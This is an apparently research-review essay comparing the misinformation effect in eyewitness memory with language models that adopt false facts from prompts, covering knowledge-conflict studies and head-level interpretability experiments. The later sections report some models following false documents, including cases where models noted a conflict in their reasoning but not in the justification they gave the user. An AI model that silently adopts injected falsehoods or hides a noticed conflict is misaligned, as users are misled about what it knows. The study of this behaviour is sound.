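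Blank and Launay pooled 25 papers in which the warning came immediately before the memory test. A warning at that point can't change how people read the false information, only how they search their memory or decide what to report. In the experiments that directly compared warned and unwarned groups, a warning raised accuracy for misled details from 51.5% to 63.3%. Accuracy for control details fell from 74.7% to 71.4%, but the drop was not significant. The gap between control and misled details shrank from about 23 points to eight.

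Blank and Launay also report that the effect shrank to 43% of its original size. They get this figure by dividing the reduced odds ratio, 1.47, by the original one, 3.40. Each ratio is the odds of a correct answer in the control condition divided by the odds in the misled condition. But an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect, so dividing the ratios overstates the remaining effect. Measured by the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, about a third of the effect remains.

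Elimination is unlikely to explain all of this improvement. Only a few of the results came from the standard test and about 40% came from recall tests, yet warnings improved memory for the original about equally in both. Blank and Launay take this as a hint that warnings do more than discredit the false answer. They may also help people tell the sources apart, or prompt a longer search of memory. In 2005, Echterhoff, Hirst and Hussy found evidence that warned people check their memories more carefully. Compared with unwarned participants, warned participants took longer over questions about details the later account had mentioned and rated their memories of original details as more vivid.

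The third that remains is harder to interpret. Some of it must come from weak warnings. But Eakin and two colleagues found in 2003 that a fair-sized effect persisted even with the most specific kind of warning, which identifies the false detail. Such a warning should eliminate both deference and confusion about the source. They attributed the result to blocking, and naming a screwdriver to rule it out may well have made the blocking worse. But when Wright used the same kind of warning in 1993, telling people that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal for breakfast, the effect almost vanished. So people don't always recover the original memory even when they know exactly what to disregard, and whether they do may depend on the materials.

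### Telling people the whole purpose

In an ordinary warning, researchers tell people that some details were wrong. In an *enlightenment* procedure, they also explain that they planted those details to see how false information affects memory. This is much like the debriefing that normally ends an experiment, except that another memory test follows.

Oeberst and Blank (2012), in *Undoing suggestive influence on memory*, used this procedure to try to reverse a misinformation effect that had already appeared. In three experiments, participants saw an event, received false information and then showed the usual effect on a memory test. The researchers then explained everything and tested them again. The effect disappeared in all three experiments, even after five weeks in the third.

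Testing the same people twice is more informative than comparing a warned group with an unwarned one, because it shows that the errors on the first test were not permanent. Oeberst and Blank attribute the reversal to how people understand their task. Participants who believe the narrative was accurate look for one answer and accept the first that seems to fit. Once they know the narrative contradicted the event, they look for two answers and try to work out which one came from the event.

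If false information routinely erased original memories, an explanation could have restored accuracy to the control level only by helping people eliminate the false answer. The reversal is therefore strong evidence against replacement as the usual cause of the effect. It is weaker evidence about which of the other accounts is right. Under the no-harm view, people who had filled a gap with the false detail would drop it and guess, as controls do, so the two groups would score the same even if no one recovered an original memory.

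Blank and Launay found the same pattern when they combined Oeberst and Blank's paper with the two others that had used enlightenment. No significant misinformation effect remained, either in memory for the original or in acceptance of the false detail. But the analysis of memory for the original used seven results, and under stricter statistical assumptions enlightenment's advantage over other warnings was only marginal. A lasting loss of a few points, like the one researchers found by pooling experiments that used the modified test, could easily go unnoticed in such a small set.

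Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that researchers have rarely checked whether a debriefing fully removes the effects of a deception on what participants believe and do. Police officers can't debrief witnesses in the same way, because an officer seldom knows what false information a witness has encountered, or whether there was any. Realistically, an officer can warn only that the witness may have encountered some. In the pooled studies, warnings of that kind were not significantly less effective than more definite ones.

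Warnings did poorly in a harder situation. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) had 309 people watch four videos of surveillance missions that shared a general plot but differed in their details. Participants then watched a supposed fellow witness describe the first mission and get some details wrong. If that mission had involved a train station café, for example, the witness might mention a coach station, which appeared in none of the videos, or a university building, which appeared in another mission. Some participants received a general warning that other people's reports could be inaccurate and that they should rely on their own memory.

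The warning reduced reports of false details when people had to recognise the right answer, but not when they recalled freely or answered questions in their own words. Similarly, Blank and Launay had noticed that warned people still accepted false details more often on recall tests than on recognition tests. They suspected that this was a chance finding because they had tried many such comparisons, but the pattern now looks more credible.

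The café may still have been in memory even though people failed to recall it. Smołka and Rubínová suggest that the warning was too general, or that people found it so hard to assign details to the right mission that no warning could help much. False details from another mission were harder to resist than entirely new ones, which fits the second suggestion. Someone who remembers seeing a university building did see one, but has placed it in the wrong video.

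### Looking for both memories in the brain

A brain scan might reveal a memory that a person doesn't report. Some evidence indicates that warnings change brain activity during the test. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, describe their earlier experiment with a silent film about a burglary and a spoken narrative that got some details wrong. During the final test, warned participants showed more activity in visual areas and less in auditory areas. More visual activity went with fewer false answers. This suggests that warned people drew more on the film and less on the narrative. However, activity in a visual area doesn't reveal whether someone is remembering a specific detail, such as the umbrella that a burglar tied a rope to, or just the burglary.

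In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of individual items. They scanned 57 students at all three stages of a misinformation experiment. The students saw eight events, such as a phone theft and school bullying, each in 50 pictures. Three hours later they read 50 sentences about each event, 12 of which contained a false detail. For example, a student who had seen a man put a blue candy box into a woman's bag read that the box was red. The next day the student chose between blue, red and a new color, white. Overall, students picked the false detail 42% of the time and the new one 14% of the time.

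The researchers concentrated on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memories of events. For each item they took the pattern of activity at one stage and measured how closely it matched the pattern for the same item at another stage. If the match was better than the average match with other items from the same event, they treated it as a trace of that item. Each theory predicts a different set of matches when people give the false answer:

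| | Picture and text | Text and test | Picture and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original never retained | No match | Match | No match |
| Original overwritten | Match | Match | No match |
| Both memories survive | Match | Match | Match |
| **Found for false answers** | Match | Match | Match |
| **Found for correct answers** | Match | No match | No match |

When students wrongly chose red, their hippocampus showed both a pattern related to the picture and one related to the sentence, as coexistence predicts. Shao and colleagues concluded that traces of the original and the false information compete during the test, and that people answer incorrectly when they misjudge the source.

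This would be close to direct evidence that the original memory survives if the pattern represented the colour blue, but it may represent only the scene. The picture and the sentence both concern a man putting a candy box into a woman's bag, and the comparison was with quite different moments in the same event. A student who saw the man and the bag but never registered the colour of the box could show the same match, as could one whose memory of the colour had changed from blue to red while their memory of the rest of the scene stayed the same. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that the detail was replaced or never taken in.

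The bottom row of the table presents another difficulty. When students answered correctly, the hippocampus showed no match with the picture at the test, although these students were the most likely to have remembered it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the trace had weakened in the hippocampus, and an exploratory analysis found signs of the original in the lateral parietal cortex, towards the side and back of the brain. They may be right, but if students can answer correctly without a hippocampal trace, then finding or not finding one is a poor guide to whether the memory exists.

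The test also included the original colour among the options, which could have produced part of the match by itself. Shao and colleagues reply that control questions involved the same kind of reading, and that the match between text and test was stronger for false answers than for correct ones. This is a reasonable defence of the evidence that the false sentence left a trace, but it doesn't answer the objection to the match between picture and test, on which the case for the original memory's survival depends.

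The same laboratory has since tried to separate details from scenes. In *Shared memories of event details in the human brain* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), participants saw one of two versions of each event, with the same plot but different details. For example, a man hid behind a lamp post in one version and a tree trunk in the other. If two people who saw the same version have more similar brain activity than two who saw different versions, the extra similarity must come from the detail. For the memory tests, the researchers scanned 43 students as they recalled the events aloud, read false information about the events and recalled them again.

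Among students who kept reporting the same true detail, two areas on the left side of the brain showed patterns specific to that detail in the final recall. No area of the cortex showed such patterns among students who had come to report the same false detail. The scans were evidently not sensitive enough to show what was in these students' memory, since they did not pick up even the false detail the students were describing at the time. The result is therefore not evidence that the original memory was erased. There were also far fewer shared false memories to analyze. Among pairs of students who had seen the same version, 313 shared a false memory and 3,492 shared a true one.

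### The order of events, reversed

The newest behavioural evidence suggests that people do not hold two competing memories. Wiechert and colleagues repeated the 1978 traffic sign experiment online, then ran two variations, and published all three studies together in July 2026.

One variation was meant to measure how far people were complying with the experimenters. The procedure stayed the same, but the test offered four alternatives instead of two, and participants bet points according to their confidence, a method close to the betting form that Loftus and colleagues had recommended in 1985. The misinformation effect shrank but did not disappear. It is unclear how much of the original effect was compliance, because the researchers changed the number of alternatives and the way of answering at the same time. The remaining effect is not necessarily damage to memory, since someone who never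 noticed the sign and sincerely believes the fellow witness would also bet on the wrong sign.

In the other variation, people encountered the misleading information before they saw the accident, and then chose between the two signs. Replacement and simple blocking both predict that people will answer correctly, while Ayers and Reder's activation model predicts that the false sign will mislead some of them. Wiechert and colleagues found no misinformation effect. They concluded that the results favour a single memory trace, or blocking, over activation.

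Those two explanations disagree about recovery. If there is a single trace, the memory of the stop sign is gone, whereas with blocking it is still there. So even if the conclusion is right, it leaves open whether a misled witness could recover the original memory.

The result may also not be such strong evidence against activation. Reversing the order puts the video closer to the test, and the control scores from 1978 showed that memory for a traffic sign fades fast. If nearly everyone remembers the sign, a false statement has few gaps in memory to fill and is unlikely to outcompete the original memory. Someone who has already read about a yield sign can also notice the contradiction while looking at the stop sign, instead of having to remember the stop sign.

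The type of test may also matter. In earlier experiments with the reversed order, people still accepted false details, but they took yes-or-no tests, on which they could accept the true detail too. Wiechert and colleagues made people choose between the true and false details. A false sign could be active enough in memory for someone to say yes to it, but less active than a sign they saw more recently. In that case, both findings would be compatible with the activation model.

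Wiechert and colleagues advise caution about their result, since the order alone may have produced it. Wiechert's doctoral thesis, *Memory on trial* (2024), had stated the conclusion more strongly, describing growing support for a single-trace mechanism in which new information overwrites the original. The article's milder wording seems better justified. Half a century after the first traffic sign experiments, the evidence still hasn't settled the question. Loftus co-authored both this article and the brain-imaging studies, whose 2023 results Shao and colleagues read as support for two separate traces.

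### What would decide the matter

A more decisive experiment would give people Oeberst and Blank's full explanation, then test them without the misleading item, and track those who had first chosen it. In the earlier example, 55 of the 100 misled people chose the hammer on the standard test and 45 chose the screwdriver. The experimenter would then explain everything and ask all 100 to choose between a hammer, a wrench and a crowbar. Those who don't remember the tool would guess, and one in three of them would be right.

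| What the false detail did | Correct out of all 100 | Correct out of the 45 who first chose the screwdriver |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote the hammer in 15 people | 50 | 15 |
| Only filled gaps in memory | 60 | 15 |
| Beat the hammer at recall, or confused 15 people about the source | 60 | 25 |

Controls, 40 of whom remember the hammer, would also get 60 right. A score below 60 would point to lost memories, and a score above 15 in the last column would show that some people who gave the false answer still remembered the true one. Neither score is enough alone, since the chance-level scores in Loftus's second-guess studies, for example, fit both of the first two rows.

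A score of 50 would still not prove replacement, because the explanation might have failed to lift a block on the original memory. Researchers would have to show that the shortfall persists with better cues and longer delays. They would also need to show that the same cues and delays revive memories where interference is known to be temporary, as it was with Windschitl's faces after 48 hours. If those memories returned and the misled ones did not, replacement would become more plausible than blocking, though an untested cue might still recover the misled memories.

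Real results would probably fall between the rows, because all of the explanations can apply within the same group of 100 people. They can even apply to one person, who may have lost the memory of the hammer, kept memories of both brands of soft drink and never noticed the coffee jar. Belli and colleagues' participants sometimes wrote down both versions of a detail, which shows that both survived, but only for that detail in that person.

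The interval between the event and the false information may affect whether the original memory is overwritten or both versions survive. Shao and colleagues suggest that when more than a day separates two related experiences, the brain may store them in different groups of neurons. Most experiments on the misinformation effect leave a gap of minutes or hours. A witness who hears a false account the following week may be more likely than participants in those experiments to keep the two versions apart.

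## Language models given false facts in a prompt

An experimenter can delete a false sentence from a language model's prompt and repeat the test, which psychologists can't do with a false narrative in a witness's memory. This is enough to settle part of the argument about whether misinformation replaces the original memory.

### Matching the two experiments

The prompt about Poland lines up with the traffic sign experiment like this:

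| | Witness | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original information | Slide of a stop sign | Training text that gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland |
| Misinformation | Question that mentions a yield sign | "The capital of Poland is London" in the prompt |
| Test | Choice between the two signs | "What is the capital of Poland?" |
| Control | Same test after a questionnaire that names no sign | Same question without the false sentence |

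"Warsaw" is the original item and "London" the misleading item. A city that the prompt doesn't mention, such as Madrid, would be a new item.

The comparison is loosest in the first row, because training is not an event the model witnessed. A student in the 1978 experiment saw one stop sign and was tested on what they had seen. A model may have trained on thousands of documents that name Warsaw as the capital of Poland, all of which adjusted the same weights. The model is therefore tested on what is true rather than what it saw, and the prompt may be the better source for that. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the 2026 World Cup final, in which Spain beat Argentina. A model trained before the match has the wrong champions in its weights, and a prompt that reports the result should change its answer.

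The false sentence is also still in the prompt when the model answers, whereas witnesses take the memory test without the narrative in front of them.

The usual control for a model also differs from McCloskey and Zaragoza's. Their control participants read a narrative with a neutral word such as "tool", whereas the model is given no passage. Yet even an irrelevant passage can change a model's answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put one before questions that ChatGPT had already answered consistently. ChatGPT repeated its earlier answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time. The researchers regarded "uncertain" as the right response to useless evidence, so the model had not necessarily lost access to its earlier answer. But comparing a false passage with no passage can overstate the harm caused by the false information. A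 closer equivalent of "tool" would be a passage about Poland that leaves out the capital.

### The argument from fixed weights

A model's answer depends on its weights and on the text in front of it:

- control answer = f(weights, question)
- misled answer = f(weights, false sentence + question)

A language model's weights do not change when a false sentence in the prompt misleads it. If the experimenter deletes the sentence and asks again, the model repeats the computation it ran without the sentence, so a model that first answered "Warsaw" will do so again. The answer can differ only because of the randomness that many services add when a model picks its words, which an experimenter can usually turn off.

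So the false sentence can't have replaced the stored fact. This follows from how the models work and needs no statistics. No similar argument works for people, because reading a narrative changes the reader's brain. The argument also does not cover a model trained on the false fact, or an agent that has saved it in its notes.

The argument doesn't settle what happens while the model produces a single answer. The model processes the text in many layers, each of which produces temporary results. The false sentence may keep "Warsaw" from appearing in those results, which would be a form of blocking. "Warsaw" may also appear but be outweighed by "London", or appear in an early layer and be gone from a later one, a kind of replacement that lasts for one answer. Or the model may arrive at both cities and give "London" because it was trained to go along with the user's text. None of these processes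 changes the weights.

Models sometimes give the answer they learned in training even while the false sentence is in the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 questions, each with a false sentence. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. When the models were told to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, but Llama 4 Maverick followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

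This resembles Oeberst and Blank's reversal of the misinformation effect in people, but there was less room to find the right answer by elimination, because the questions were open-ended and ruling out David Nutter doesn't produce the name Gus Trikonis. An answer that differs from the false sentence can still be wrong. Even with no false sentence in the prompt, the five models were right only 40% to 62% of the time on a larger set of such questions.

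Telling a language model to answer from its own knowledge works less well when a passage in the prompt plausibly contradicts that knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 this instruction for multiple-choice questions. It gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

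As in the first traffic sign experiment, the 55-point gap combines help from one text with harm from another. The plausible passages also came from collections where questions have more than one defensible answer, so some of them may not have been false. Still, GPT-5.2 did far better with the implausible passages, which contradicted its usual answers just as directly. Its usual answer must therefore have been available for many of the questions on which it followed a plausible passage.

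### Facts the model never learned

Fouilhé and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on models that anyone can download. They tested 31 models, from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to a Qwen3 model with 32 billion. The prompts covered six kinds of fact: national capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, and companies' founders and headquarters. For capitals, the researchers paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals to make 47,299 prompts. The other kinds had between 193 and 532 prompts each. Each model continued the text for up to ten tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers checked whether the true or the false answer appeared.

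On average, the models gave the true answer 24% of the time. The figure was 58% for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company founders and headquarters.

The researchers also tested the models without the false sentence, and many had nothing for it to override. The 7% is therefore weak evidence that a single false sentence can override almost anything a model has learned about companies. None of the GPT-2 models, and none of the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, could name a single book's author. These models resemble McCloskey and Zaragoza's participants who never noticed the hammer. For official languages and capitals, however, models with at least 1.4 billion weights usually got 85% or more right without the false sentence, so a false answer there usually means that the prompt overrode something the model had learned.

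A common measure in this field hides the distinction. The *memorization ratio* is the number of times a model gives its original answer, divided by the number of times it gives either the original or the substitute from the prompt:

- memorization ratio = original ÷ (original + substitute)

A model that has learned every author but always follows the prompt has a ratio of 0, and so does a model that has learned no authors, so a ratio of 0 doesn't show which kind of model it is. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out this problem for questions with the lowest ratios.

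A model that can't name a book's author may still have information about the book in its weights. Fouilhé and colleagues also compared the probability that each model gave to the true answer with the probability it gave to a random wrong one, again with no false sentence in the prompt. Every model gave the true answer the higher probability at least half the time for every kind of fact. The researchers conclude that the weights favour the truth even where a model can't produce it, much as people can recognise a name that they can't recall. Guessing would also be right half the time, so this evidence is persuasive only for models that scored well above that.

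### Size, repetition and wording

Larger models kept the learned answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of learned answers across all 31 models. This must be partly because larger models had learned more, since unaided recall also rose with size, from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 53% for the largest. The trend differed between model families and was weak for GPT-2. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of learned answers by about 13 points in Qwen3 models and raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

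When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the same claim, all 31 models adopted the false answer more often. The increases ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. The smallest were in GPT-2 models that already gave the false answer more than 90% of the time after the single sentence. The largest was in an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which went from 39% to 97%.

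Persuasion may not fully explain the passage's effect, because some models also responded to unrelated text. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, one Pythia model went from choosing the false capital 29% of the time to 93%. The same filler made several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models choose it less often. Only the passage about the false claim worked on every model, so its content probably matters, though not in the same way for every model. Stating the false capital twice, without any argument, also made every Pythia model choose it at least 85% of the time.

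The smallest models may adopt a false answer with very little processing of what the sentence means. The researchers changed "is" to "is not", so the prompt correctly denied that London was the capital of Poland. The smallest Pythia model preferred the wrong city to the right one 96% of the time when the prompt asserted it and 97% when the prompt denied it. For the largest model, the rate fell from 51% to 9%. The small model's behaviour resembles Ayers and Reder's activation model, in which a recently mentioned item is active with no record of why. It would be a mistake to count its answers as acceptance of misinformation.

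The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the standard "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant model never preferred the learned capital. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model preferred it 95% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but the full comparison of 31 models gives it as 95. Most of the newer models had swings of well over 50 points.

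This is the paper's most useful result on what happens to the original memory. The weights and the false sentence were the same in both versions, so the standard question had failed to retrieve an answer that another cue could. Memory researchers have looked for such a cue since Bekerian and Bowers asked their questions in the order of the slides. The result also means that no single percentage describes how strongly a model retains what it learned.

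How the prompt introduces the false detail also matters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares five ways of giving the language model Minerva-7B a falsehood. The falsehood persisted when a question about something else took it for granted, such as how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, but not when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth. In one comparison, the model got 16 items wrong only when the question presupposed the falsehood, and one item wrong only when the falsehood was an explicit premise. Loftus and colleagues' 1978 question about the Datsun also presupposed the false detail. The Minerva-7B result is based on one fairly small model and a few dozen errors, so it may not hold for other models.

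### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Two well-known earlier studies seem to contradict each other. In the first, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They gave these passages to T5 models they had trained to answer questions from documents. A model trained on the Natural Questions dataset still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. Longpre and colleagues considered this a fault, because a system that ignores its documents can't keep up when facts change.

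The analysis included only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap. Those answers don't necessarily show prior knowledge, because the model had been given the unaltered passage and could have read "Germany" there. The memorization ratio was 29.5% for questions from the model's own training set and 1.5% for new questions whose answers had not appeared in it. The models may have had little to remember for the second group.

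Adding altered passages to the training data also nearly eliminated the habit, reducing the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. Whether a model follows a document therefore depends partly on how it has learned to use documents and partly on how firmly it has learned the fact.

Xie and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion two years later. They asked eight models for an answer and a supporting paragraph, and dropped the cases where a model changed its answer when shown its own paragraph. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. When two such passages were the only evidence, the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model kept its original answer rather than switching to the new one, was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

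Jeripity Venkata argues that the two studies differ mainly in the quality of the false text. Swapping a name leaves clues to the original that a passage written from scratch doesn't contain. Jeripity Venkata did not test this directly, but Xie and colleagues had already given the same models both kinds of passage. The models mostly resisted the swapped names and mostly accepted the fluent passages written from scratch. In one sentence with a swapped name, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C."

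This comparison is good evidence because it removes the difference between Longpre's small trained readers and later chatbots. It doesn't show that a false claim needs supporting detail. In Jeripity Venkata's own experiment, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted the false answer at least 97% of the time after a single bare sentence. Evidence in the text that something is wrong may be what protects a model.

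Some of the claims that Xie and colleagues' models adopted from their prompts were true. On one of the two question sets, ChatGPT's original answers were wrong about as often as they were right, and the researchers kept both kinds. For example, ChatGPT had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. A model that switched to the passage's answer in such a case corrected an error.

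### When the learned answer is also in the text

Jeripity Venkata's framework distinguishes three regimes. In the first, the model is given only the contradicting text, and the quality of that text matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also a candidate, and the outcome depends on how well the model has learned the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use, and they usually determine the outcome.

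Xie and colleagues examined the second situation by showing models one passage supporting their original answer and one contradicting it. A model with no memory of the fact, choosing a passage at random, would give the original answer 50% of the time, or 33% when two of three passages contradicted it. GPT-4 kept its original answer 65% and 50% of the time, respectively, which the researchers called confirmation bias. The bias is less clear in ChatGPT, which kept its answer 43% and 30% of the time.

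More evidence can also make a model rely less on its memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained to read many passages at once gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time on Natural Questions.

To create the second situation, Jeripity Venkata had models answer 450 questions and then showed them the false sentence in the next turn of the conversation. Claude adopted the false answer 85% of the time, down from 99%, and GPT-5.5 did so 84% of the time, down from 98%. By contrast, Chan and colleagues found that recalling an event first made people report more false details. But a model's first answer stays in the conversation, so the model is more like a witness who can reread their own written statement. The models were also told in the second turn that a new source disagreed, which works as a mild warning. For these reasons, the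 lower rates can't be due entirely to a stronger influence from what the models learned in training.

Some of the resistance comes from the weights. The conversation had the same form for every question, yet Claude adopted the false answer on 95% of the obscure topics and 72% of the popular ones. Four of the five models showed a clear difference, and Gemini showed hardly any. The number of times a fact appears in training is probably not the only influence. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes tests in which a prompt overrode unchanging facts more easily than facts that change often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most firmly stored facts resist best, since the training text should support unchanging facts most consistently. Augenstein also warns that artificial test passages exaggerate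 how often models reject what they read.

### Facts the models demonstrably know

The models in these experiments adopted some false facts because they didn't know the true ones, but that can't explain why the strongest models adopted nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 answered 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly on its own, yet it followed the bare false sentence on 98.4% of all the questions. Even if it knew the right answer every time it resisted, it must have given the false answer to at least 97% of the questions it could answer. Knowledge made more difference for Llama. When the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

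Among downloadable models with up to 32 billion weights, larger ones tend to keep more of their learned answers. This trend may not extend to commercial models, since some of the leading ones in 2026 dropped almost all of theirs after a single sentence in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues also used plain text without the usual chat formatting, and their ten-token limit gave reasoning models no room to reason through a conflict, so their results may be a poor guide to how a finished chatbot behaves.

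Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. To account for gaps in knowledge, they used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time unaided. Many came from a difficult exam-style benchmark in health, psychology and economics. One question describes a man with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around his heart. The false document for this question, written like an encyclopedia article with references, recommends draining his chest instead and explains away the symptoms that don't fit.

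The models chose the document's answer more than half the time on every set of questions except one, whose false claims were often absurd. The models had shown they could answer these questions, so missing knowledge can't explain most of those choices. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. The psychology documents misled the models most.

The models also had to write a short justification. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the document conflicted with the learned answer, and in those cases the model usually gave the learned answer. This doesn't prove that detecting a conflict makes a model less likely to repeat false information, because conflicts are easier to detect when the document is implausible, and implausible documents are also easier to reject. Putnam and colleagues faced the same problem in interpreting results from students who noticed that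 a text contradicted the photographs.

In some cases, a model pointed out the conflict but still gave the false answer. Luo and colleagues call this *flagged adoption*, and it was most common in Gemini and Qwen. More often, the model followed the document without comment, which they call *silent adoption*. Flagged adoption is the clearest behavioural sign that the learned information can remain available when a model gives the false answer, as the original detail did for the participants who wrote down both the hammer and the screwdriver. Silent adoption is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues describe it as a failure to register the conflict, but Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user, so a model that follows the document without comment may still have computed the correct answer.

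## How stored and supplied answers compete inside a model

Researchers can check whether a model that answers "London" also computed "Warsaw" at an earlier step, because they can read every intermediate result of its calculation. They can also change one of those results and see how that affects the answer.

### From a prompt to an answer

A model represents each token of its prompt as a long list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights has 32. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. A head may copy "London" from the false sentence to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. The layer's *feed-forward network* processes each position separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. At the word "Poland", it may add information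 about Warsaw, which later heads then carry to the end of the prompt.

Every head and feed-forward layer adds its output to a running total. From the final total, the model calculates a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token, and then turns these scores into probabilities:

- probability of an answer = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all possible answers

This is the ratio rule from the earlier example of the hammer and the screwdriver, with e^(logit) as the strength of each item.

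The formula can illustrate a modified test for a model. The logits here are invented, and the only possible answers are Warsaw, London and Madrid. The prompt may contain the false sentence about London, but it never mentions Madrid.

| | Warsaw's logit | London's logit | Madrid's logit | Warsaw, all three allowed | Warsaw against Madrid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false sentence | 6 | 2 | 2 | 96.5% | 98% |
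| Pure competition | 6 | 7 | 2 | 27% | 98% |
| Stronger pure competition | 6 | 10 | 2 | 1.8% | 98% |
| Competition and suppression | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1.8% | 73% |

In *pure competition*, the false sentence raises London's logit and leaves Warsaw's unchanged. Warsaw loses to London but still beats Madrid by the same margin as before. In *suppression*, the false sentence also lowers Warsaw's logit, which makes it a form of blocking. Warsaw loses to London in both cases, so only the comparison with Madrid can tell them apart.

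An experimenter has to look at the probabilities to see the difference. A model that always gives its most probable answer would choose Warsaw over Madrid in every row, and an experimenter who saw only those answers would miss the suppression. Loftus and colleagues recommended betting forms for a similar reason, since these forms also record more than a single choice.

### Scaling individual heads

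Yu and colleagues searched a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights for attention heads that promote one answer over the other. They calculated how much each of its 384 heads added to the logits of the true and false capitals. A head in layer 15 consistently added more to the true capital's logit.

They then multiplied that head's contribution by −0.7 and reran all 62,992 of their prompts. The share of answers giving the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share giving the true one fell from 43% to 4%. A single head can therefore decide many of these answers. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's support for the true capital instead of just removing it, so the result exaggerates how much the model normally depends on that head.

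Strengthening the same head raised the share of answers naming the true capital to only about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because the facts are in the feed-forward layers. The head also promoted geographical words in general. When they applied the same change to questions about other subjects, such as who makes a computer chip, the model gave fewer true answers, fewer false ones, and more that were neither.

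Yu and colleagues also counted how often each country and capital appeared in Pythia's training text. The model kept the true capital more often when the country was more common in that text, as the ratio rule would predict. But it adopted an obscure false capital such as Palikir more readily than a famous one such as Beijing, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity simply made an answer stronger. Perhaps this is because the model has learned so firmly that Beijing is China's capital. Fouilhé and colleagues found the effect of the country's frequency in only 17 of their 31 models, and not in the largest.

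In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tracked the true and false answers through the model's layers. Given prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the smallest GPT-2 continued with the false name 96% of the time. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the running total after each layer into logits, as if the calculation ended there. The average logits of both names rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The false name's logit began to exceed the true name's after the fifth layer, but both kept rising.

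Two heads contributed most to suppressing the false name. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false name by five, the true name won 50% of the time, up from 4%. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, a similar change to three heads raised the true name's win rate from 30% to 50%. Pure competition predicts this, because weakening the false answer should be enough for the true one to win.

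### How far the result holds

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced these findings but found problems with the prompts. GPT-2 was supposed to be able to recall the true answer to all 10,000 prompts, but without the false statement it ranked that answer first for only 5,179. More than half of the prompts came from two categories in which the product's name usually contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so GPT-2 could have copied "Microsoft" from the prompt without recalling anything.

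Dotsinski and colleagues combined these prompts with a similar set made for Pythia and removed those that GPT-2 could not answer unaided, which left 6,098. Their counts come close to a modified test, though they did not present them that way. With the two heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer 2,722 times, the false answer 3,177 times and something else about 200 times. When it did not give the false answer, it gave the true one 93% of the time. If the false statement had strongly suppressed the true answers, GPT-2 should have given other words more often.

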